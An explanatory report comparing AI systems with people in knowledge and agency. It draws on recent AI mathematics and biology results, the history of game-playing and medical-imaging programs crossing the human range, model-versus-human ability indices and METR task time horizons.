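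This was still useful, because papers on one problem may be scattered across fields that use different terms. The imagined agent should excel at this kind of discovery from the first day, since it would already have read the relevant paper. It would need enough mathematical understanding to recognise that a theorem stated in other words answers the question, but it would not have to prove anything new.

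Epoch AI has since tested whether models can also find new proofs. For the test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic resolved none.

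Astra resolved five problems in all when Epoch AI also gave it repeated attempts and larger budgets, which cost more than $220,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon". The number of solutions has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which lists solutions from any source, included 17 by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

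One of Astra's five results answers a question that Erdős first considered in 1931: how small can the largest of n different whole numbers be if no two groups of them have the same sum? The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and the largest is half of 2⁴. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and the largest is seven-sixteenths of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that the largest number, as a fraction of 2ⁿ, can never fall below some fixed positive level, however many numbers there are. Mathematicians had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be made as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

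A typical adult can understand this question, but specialists failed to answer it for decades, probably not because they lacked a fact. Astra's disproof uses linear algebra, and Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's argument on another of the five problems elementary. All five models in the benchmark had the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but only one solved anything. In an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, adding this library made no difference to the models' accuracy. The models had presumably learned much of the literature in training, so these comparisons show the value of extra access rather than of knowledge itself. Even so, the solutions seem to be due mostly to reasoning far beyond a typical adult's. An agent with ordinary judgement and the same library would probably have solved none of the 68 problems.

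Breadth of knowledge may matter more for some other proofs. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, which is unusually fast, related techniques had solved other important problems. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a new idea.

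### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is larger and harder to judge. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about one in ten. The estimate is rough because OpenAI left out results it considered insignificant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

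About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious, in those without a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae says outside experts found the error, while OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

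Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about ten earlier results from Astra. This is difficult when the accompanying paper is badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

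Until experts have understood more of these proofs, nobody can say how many combine known methods and how many contain new ideas. The verified ones already make Tabarrok's joke look better than it did in early 2025. Zvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that getting a result often takes only asking the right question and giving the model time. After OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, people got two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove one of them in an ordinary chat. But those people already knew that a model could solve the problem, which nobody can look up before a model has solved it.

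Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics, choosing a question is harder than answering it. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has done some of what Wolf thought models could not.

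### A disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so claims of discovery there take longer to check. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that its model had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they used a language model in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Ordinary software searches genetic databases for features specified in advance, so it misses unexpected ones. Claude read the DNA sequences directly and noticed an unusual pattern of repeats beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Knowledge matters here because recognizing a pattern as unusual requires knowing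 what is normal.

The search also took 950 agents 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. If all of them worked the whole time, that is almost 20,000 hours, or about ten working years for one person. Anthropic says this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months, which is presumably shorter because she would not look at everything. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, considers AI good at finding rare things in large amounts of data when experts direct it, and notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

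Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first identified the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. Two mathematicians have made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. OpenAI denies using their ideas.

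If Mestre is right about the dates, some people already knew about the system before it appeared in the published literature. Whether the imagined agent could have discovered it then depends on what "everything ever recorded" includes. If that includes private files, the agent would have read about the system in Mestre's drafts rather than discovering it. With only published work, it would have needed the patience to read through the sequences, and perhaps an expert's sense of which oddities were worth reporting. Neither requires reasoning as exceptional as that in Astra's proofs. But nobody yet knows what the system does, and reading alone is unlikely to reveal it.

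Anthropic's next biological result, in November 2026, included more laboratory work. Vaults are hollow protein structures that biologists discovered in animal cells in 1986 and still cannot explain. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found possible vault proteins in bacteria and in the viruses that infect them. The candidates did not surprise the biochemist Edward Marcotte, because earlier research had pointed to them. He considered the laboratory proof that they form vaults the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much Claude had contributed and how much the company's money had.

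According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Claude helped the scientists choose 44 genes to test in bacteria. Fifteen produced protein that the scientists could purify, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like structures. The imagined agent might have drawn up a similar list from the database, but it would still have had to grow the bacteria to learn which proteins formed these structures.

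## How long earlier machines stayed at human level

Machines have gone from beginner level to better than the best people at several games, and they match specialists at reading some medical images. Each could do only one thing, and none had anything like a typical adult's agency. But people kept dated records of the machines' performance, so we can count the years they took to cross the human range.

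The table's estimates for limit poker and ImageNet come from the forum post *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The rest come from the pages listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*. Limit poker is poker with fixed bet sizes. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that software has to sort into 1,000 categories. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar, which doctors diagnose from photographs.

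| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program at a beginner's rating of about 800 | 2006: a program with a higher rating than any person's | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: a program that easily beats novices | 1994: six draws with the world champion | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: victory over the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
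| StarCraft | 1998: programs that can beat a new player | 2018: victory over a strong professional | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: a program just below specialists | 2016: a program level with specialists | 20 |
| Limit poker | 1997: a program better than average | 2015: a program nobody can beat | 18 |
| ImageNet | 2013: about twice the human error rate | 2017: half the human error rate | 4 |

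### Where each crossing starts and ends

These figures cover different ranges of skill. The 18-year figure for poker, for example, starts above the level of the average player and ends with Cepheus, a program that plays so close to perfectly that nobody can expect to win against it. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. If the endpoint were beating professionals, the figure would be roughly a decade.

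The early dates are often little better than guesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on a programmer's informed estimates, because the first Go programs did not play in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts from a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM showed on television in 1956. The evidence that it played reasonably well includes a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it. The end date for draughts is also uncertain, because the champion, Marion Tinsley, drew six games with the program Chinook and then withdrew because he had cancer. The match suggests only that the two were about equal.

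StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the end date on DeepMind's AlphaStar beating a professional called MaNa 5–0. MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's world series, so the result does not show that AlphaStar was better than the best player. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa considers this complaint mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019).

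DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, it then did better than 99.8% of players, so it was still within the human range. This slower version is the better comparison for the imagined agent, which gets no extra speed.

The ImageNet crossing was the fastest, but it may be the weakest evidence of general ability. A Microsoft system first beat the human error rate of about 5.1% in 2015, with 4.94%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses different criteria and finds that machines took three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. At error rates near 5%, a better score may therefore partly reflect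 a closer match with the labellers' habits. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed such models in real applications.

The eye disease estimate starts near the top of the human range. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs with an average for 14 ophthalmologists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The first automatic system, in 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it missed fewer cases than the doctors but raised about three times as many false alarms. In late 2016 a Google system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, matching the eight ophthalmologists in its test. Johnson says this took about ten years, but 1996 and 2016 are 20 years apart.

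Other systems did not necessarily match Google's. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. A patient could therefore be screened by a system at or below human level years after the best one had matched specialists.

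### The chess record

Chess has the longest and most detailed record, and a scale on which equal steps have the same meaning. Under the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's lead in rating points and E is the player's expected share of the available points, counting a draw as half a win. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 in 2006, when Garry Kasparov had the highest human rating, 2851. A lead of 51 points gives an expected score of 57%. By 2020 the best program's rating was 3558, 676 points above the highest human rating ever reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. That lead gives an expected score of 98%, so in 100 games the person would score about two points, for example by drawing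 four.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) puts the program's chance of winning at about 99.9% when it leads by 700 Elo points. That seems too high, because the Elo formula gives an expected score of only about 98%.

Even after chess programs had far surpassed people, a person could still beat one that played with a large enough handicap. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, one of the strongest programs, 5–1 in games that Komodo started without one of its knights.

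The programs gained (2902 − 800) / 49, or about 43 points a year, between 1957 and 2006. From 2006 to 2020 they gained (3558 − 2902) / 14, or about 47 points a year. Their average rate of progress therefore changed little after they passed the best people. This fits Sotala's argument that progress has no natural reason to stop at the human level, but it doesn't support the idea that progress speeds up sharply there.

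Progress was less steady from year to year. Bilalić and colleagues show that the best publicly available programs improved quickly until the mid-2000s. After a jump in strength, they barely improved for a few years, then began to make small, regular gains in the mid-2010s.

The average rated chess player is at about 1500 and the best person at 2882, so the formula gives a time at human level, W, of (2882 − 1500) / 43, or about 32 years. However, the average rated player is much better than a typical adult, who may hardly know the rules. Counting from a beginner's rating of 800 gives about 48 years.

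The 1957 rating comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it. Tournament results offer a partial check. Mac Hack VI, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ended 1968 with an American rating of 1529, close to the average for American tournament players. If that counts as average, programs took about 38 years to get from average to the top. American ratings ran about 100 points above international ones, so the true time may be a little shorter.

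Elo ratings are comparable only among players who meet the same opponents, and the best programs got theirs mainly by playing other programs. If the scales for programs and people were 100 points apart, the date when programs passed the best person would shift by a little over two years. That would hardly affect an estimate of 30 to 40 years, but a 100-point error could easily reverse a lead of 51 points. Matches between people and programs are therefore better evidence for the exact date.

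The improvement came from better software as well as faster computers. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of 2898 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. It could play this well at less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's search speed because programmers had found better ways to choose which positions to examine and to judge them.

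Go programs improved much less evenly than chess programs. The version of AlphaGo that beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 lost 89 of 100 games to a version that DeepMind announced in October. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 360 points, a gain that took chess programs more than eight years. A program's results against its predecessor may exaggerate how much better it would do against people. Even so, an average over thirty years would have been a poor guide to how fast Go programs improved at the end of that period.

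### Close matches and useful partners

Programs took 49 years to cross the whole range of human ability in chess, but their matches with champions were close for only about nine. Kasparov won both his games against the program Deep Thought in 1989 and beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. He lost the 1997 rematch 3½–2½ and complained that Deep Blue's team could study hundreds of his games, while he had not seen its recent ones.

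In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz after practising against a copy of the program for months. Kasparov drew two matches against programs in 2003. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in November 2005 is the last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz without winning a game.

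Elo ratings may help explain why this period was so short. A program rated 200 points below the champion can expect to score 24%, and one rated 200 points above can expect 76%. A program that gains 43 points a year takes about nine years to go from the first rating to the second. The period was even shorter in no-limit poker, where players can bet any amount. The program Claudico finished in a statistical tie with its professional opponents in 2015, and its successor Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017.

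People could still improve a chess program's play after they could no longer beat it. In 1998 Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer before choosing a move. An online tournament in 2005 let people and computers team up freely, and two American amateurs won it against a field that included grandmasters. They were weaker at chess than the grandmasters but better at working with the software.

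Gwern calls a machine "ultrahuman" once no person can improve its results. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, Gwern expected chess programs to reach this point between 2011 and 2020. The newsletter itself gives the date as 2020, but a 2017 tournament suggests it was slightly earlier. Zor, a program playing alone, won that year's Ultimate Challenge on the Infinity Chess site, and the best team of person and computer came third. One tournament is not conclusive, especially since strong programs draw so many games, and Kasparov still believed that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best programs. But if 2017 is about right, people remained useful partners for roughly 11 years after programs surpassed the best human players.

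Doctors could also improve on the results of a program that already performed at their level. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes a study in which ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images for diabetic retinopathy. The doctors and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. But according to Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy*, general ophthalmologists who had the algorithm's help only matched its accuracy, while retina specialists began to exceed it.

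*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Margondai and colleagues think the most common reason is that people accept the AI's answer without checking it.

The average result is a poor guide to any one partnership, because about 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Most of the experiments also used simple systems that predate today's language models. Still, the results from chess and eye disease suggest that a human partner needs enough skill to see when the machine is wrong. An expert could therefore remain useful to the imagined agent for some time after it passed her, while a typical adult might only make its results worse.

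### Whether people improved too

The formula for time at human level assumes that the best person's performance stays the same. Margondai and colleagues similarly assume that the human baseline "does not improve at all". In chess, the top human rating did rise, from Kasparov's 2720 in 1985 to Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. That is between five and six points a year, compared with about 43 for programs.

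Part of that rise could reflect changes in the pool of players, since a rating only measures results against other people. Bilalić and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing players' moves with those of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. They analysed more than 11.6 million moves played between 1985 and 2021 by each year's 20 best players overall, 20 best under 20 and 20 best over 65. All three groups mostly improved. The under-20s improved suddenly around 1999, when home computers and the internet were giving young players everywhere access to strong programs and large collections of games.

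Among the best players, accuracy correlated with the strength of the best available program (0.75). That is weak evidence that programs caused the improvement, because any two things that grow over the same decades will correlate. The newer programs based on neural networks had no clear effect on the best players. Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and changed his style, but his most accurate play was in 2012 and 2013, years before AlphaZero existed.

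The evidence that machines made people better is stronger in Go. Choi and colleagues, cited by Bilalić and colleagues, found that the quality of players' moves hardly changed until a free program based on neural networks appeared in early 2017. Within two years, move quality had risen by about two percentage points, and young players gained the most. Shin and colleagues found that Korean players who were in the army at the time and had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

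Almost three decades of improvement by the best human chess players kept them ahead of programs for only about four more years. On the Swedish list of computer ratings that Bilalić and colleagues use, the best program reached the top human rating of 1985 in 2002 and the level Carlsen later reached in 2006. AI Impacts adds that Carlsen's record is probably higher than it would have been without programs to learn from.

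People who competed with the imagined agent could learn from it, as customer-support workers learned from their assistant. They would stay comparable to it for longer if it explained its methods or they could study its results. But the chess record suggests that they would catch up only slightly unless the agent improved slowly.

### Crossings that did not finish

The table leaves out slow recent crossings, so it may overstate how much crossings have shortened. Those that began in the 1950s took around 40 or 50 years, those from the late 1990s about 20, and the one from 2013 only four. But AI Impacts and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* collected these cases in the early 2020s, when slower crossings that began around 2013 were still going on. A crossing that began that year could be included only if it took less than about ten years.

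Leaving out unfinished crossings also makes the average too short. Suppose machines reached beginner's level at four tasks in 1970 and need 10, 30, 50 and 110 years to pass the best person. By 2026 three of the crossings have finished, and their average is 30 years. The average for all four is 50. (These figures are invented.)

Handling objects is one task missing from the table. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* begins its history with WABOT-1, a Japanese robot from 1972 that could grip things and took about 45 seconds per step. Later robots could twist the cap off a bottle or solve a Rubik's cube with one hand, but the post gives no date when robots matched even a beginner across ordinary tasks. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which Margondai and colleagues cite, found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Robots had not clearly entered the human range after 54 years, while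 chess programs took 49 years to cross it.

Progress in driving was also slow. Experimental cars drove themselves on European motorways in the 1990s, but the software was still within the human range when Alexander wrote about it in 2017. Driverless taxis have since begun carrying passengers in some cities.

Games were easier for machines because they have fixed rules and quick, clear results, so it is risky to apply the table to a shop, where the agent would have to handle deliveries and awkward employees. But the early programs ran on computers far slower than today's, and programmers had to build each one for a single task. An agent with a typical adult's ability to learn would not need new engineering for each skill. The record therefore probably underestimates how long the agent would stay at human level in work with slow or unclear feedback, and may overestimate it for work that resembles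 a game.

Chess also suggests that recorded knowledge achieves little without skill. The version of Deep Fritz that played Kramnik in 2006 had a large library of opening moves and a table of perfect play for endings with up to five pieces. Programs had long been able to store far more recorded chess than any person can remember, but they needed decades of improvements in search and in judging positions before they could reliably beat a champion.

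A machine that has passed the best person can still have weaknesses that an ordinary opponent could exploit. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. It won by steering games towards unusual positions in which KataGo did not detect that a large ring of its own stones was in danger. A strong amateur then learned the trick and beat KataGo himself. KataGo did not learn during these games, so it could keep losing in the same way until its developers retrained it. A typical adult would probably suspect something after a few such defeats and play differently, and the imagined agent should be able to do the same.

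## How current AI models compare with people in knowledge and agency

Current language models are the closest existing systems to the imagined agent. They are trained on far more text than any person could read, and developers have turned them into agents that write software, run shops and search for enzymes. But unlike the imagined agent, which has all of a typical adult's agency, current models have only some parts of it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure models' knowledge and agency separately and to compare each with people's.

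### People and models on one scale

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed a method that uses many models' scores on many tests to estimate, on a single scale, how capable each model is and how hard each test is. The method can therefore compare two models that never took the same test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added people to this scale by collecting published human scores on these tests and entering each group of people as if it were another model.

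| Group | Score | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached by GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The average humans are mostly people researchers hired online. Skilled generalists are well-educated people, often answering questions outside their own field. Domain experts usually have, or are studying for, a doctorate in the subject.

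The dates imply that scores rise by about 0.8 points a year, so the formula gives a time at human level, W, of (4.53 − 0.55) / 0.8, or about five years. Using either end of the lab's 95% interval for the last date, May 2027 to March 2028, changes this by only a few months. By comparison, chess programs took about 32 years to get from the level of the average rated player to that of the best.

The interval understates the uncertainty because the top performers' score is based on only two people's results. One is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90% on a set of competition problems. The other is the best player of a game of guessing where a photograph was taken. The lab later moved the medallist down to the domain-expert group. If the committee of experts, rather than the top performers, counted as the top of the human range, W would be three years.

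The lab also left out eight of its 38 tests, mostly of common sense and simple visual reasoning. With these included, the average human ranked above the experts, because researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense questions, which used to be hard for models, and experts on difficult science. The five-year figure therefore applies only to technical and scientific questions with definite answers.

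The forecast also assumes that models keep improving at the same rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company estimates that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

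### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four abilities and expanded the list of human groups to nine. These include committees of average people and two groups of high-school students. The expected score S on a test in this kind of model is:

S = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−x))

x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d

Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's four abilities, w₁ to w₄ are weights for how much the test depends on each ability, d is the test's difficulty, and c is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 if every question has four options. The calculation finds the abilities, weights and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

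In an example with invented figures, the imagined agent is rated 4 for knowledge and 1 for agency, an expert is rated 3 and 2, and guessing doesn't help. On a test with a difficulty of 3 and weights of 1 for knowledge and 0.5 for agency, the agent scores 82% and the expert 73%. If the weights are swapped, the agent scores 50% and the expert 62%.

Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version that multiplies them, so that a test requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge, perhaps because there were too few scores. The lab's results are therefore weak evidence that knowledge can make up for poor agency.

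The lab named the four abilities after the tests that depend on them most.

| Ability | The best models at the end of August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine human groups | |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
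| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models | |

Current AI models are close to the AI in the thought experiment, with knowledge above everyone's and agency somewhere in the human range. The evidence is strongest for knowledge. On a set of chemistry questions, experts with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. On a similar set in biology, the scores were 61% and 88%. But every model the lab has placed on this scale since 2023 scored above the human groups, including models that nobody would have trusted to do science. The tests evidently reward remembering facts from a whole field, and a specialist knows only part of it.

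The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar lead using its own unpublished questions, which required written answers. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology score in early 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher, which would mean answering about 61% of the questions correctly. They were still poor at designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA, from start to finish. They could find the right sequences in online databases, but they failed at steps such as joining the sequences in the correct order.

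The institute also found that people with no scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol if they used a leading model instead of only the internet. When Hong and colleagues had novices carry out laboratory work by hand, access to models made no clear difference to how many finished. Models seem to help people much more with writing protocols than with carrying them out.

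### How secure the result for agency is

It is much less certain that models have reached the level of a skilled generalist in agency. Only 6% of the cells in the lab's table of test-takers and tests contain a score, and the average test-taker has scores on about six tests. The lab lists no human scores for the Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro or GBAEval, which are three of the tests that best define agency. One of the few relevant human scores comes from students who completed 72% of their tasks using unfamiliar software.

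With so few scores, many answers fit equally well, so the lab had to add assumptions to get a stable one. It assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, that a committee is at least as good as its members, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. These assumptions are reasonable, but because of the first, the results are not evidence that experts have more agency than generalists.

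Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups much lower on agency, with models about to pass all of them. Those four runs also put models still below the average person on abstract puzzles, while the other six put them above. Both versions fit the known scores equally well. The forecast dates come from the six runs that agree with one another, and their 95% intervals for agency span many years. The mid-2027 date for passing a committee of experts is therefore one possible reading of very little data.

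### Two crossings with dates

Individual tests show more clearly how fast language models can cross parts of the human range. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists for people with doctorates. When it appeared in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%, according to Margondai and colleagues. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%.

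That score is probably from GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of the best questions, on which two groups of experts scored 70% and 81%. The model's score is higher than both. Highly educated people from other fields scored 22% on the same questions, slightly worse than guessing. The best model of 2023 was therefore already well ahead of them, and newer models passed the experts about a year later.

ARC-AGI-2 comes closer to testing reasoning without knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The average person scores about 60%, and the median attempt takes 2.2 minutes. The best models scored under 5% when the test came out in March 2025, and the best commercial systems were still far below people at the end of that year. In February 2026 the best model scored 84.6%.

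Models therefore passed the average person within a year on a test meant to be one where general knowledge doesn't help. This counts against the idea that they cross the human range quickly only where they can look up the answer. But they had not passed everyone, since a panel of people together solved nearly all the puzzles. Developers could also prepare their models for this type of puzzle, while most of the people were seeing it for the first time.

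Some models may have gone further in mathematics. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. The same post calls AI still very bad at writing.

### Why people at the tiers already passed still have jobs

A reader of the lab's first index objected that models cannot have surpassed average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts, because these people are all still employable. The lab replied that real experts took the tests and scored lower than the models, but that a test leaves out much of an expert's job, such as dealing with ambiguity and working on something for weeks.

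The reader's objection shows that "domain expert" is a misleading name for a score on short questions, but employment is a slow and indirect measure of ability. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* points out that a new record on a test won't by itself persuade companies to hand work over. People also keep jobs for reasons other than being the best at them. Professional chess players, for example, still make a living about twenty years after chess programs became better than them.

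A better test of the objection is to give models work that resembles a job and see how much of it they finish.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. It counts length in the time a skilled person would need, so a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long an expert takes for each task, mostly in software, and then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has this form:

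P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled almost eight times in about three years.

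Most jobs require a success rate higher than 50%, so the 50% horizon is too generous for them. The horizon of Mythos Preview is 16 hours at 50% success and about four hours at 80%. These figures make b equal to 1, and the formula then gives a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and 99% on a task of about ten minutes. If a manager's week consisted of ten separate four-hour tasks, the model would succeed at all ten about one week in nine.

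The latest figures are also very uncertain. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, because the best models now solve most of them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. Cotra, who works at METR, still thinks progress has been faster than she expected. In January 2026, when the horizon was about five hours, she predicted it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a model had closed half of that gap.

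The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can reflect a small or large gain in ability, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise between GPT-4 and o1 was in the easier range below 30 minutes, while the rise since then reflects larger gains in ability.

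METR uses people only to measure how long the tasks are, so a model's time horizon doesn't show where the model falls within the human range. A typical adult could run a shop for a year, even though she could not do most of the programming tasks at all.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are also too unlike real work to tell us much. He objects to the small and biased sample of people who supplied the human times, and cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score all the answers, no other person or agent is involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks punish mistakes. Running a shop is different in each of these ways. A manager deals with suppliers and employees, has limited money, and can't take back an order for 500 candles that nobody wants.

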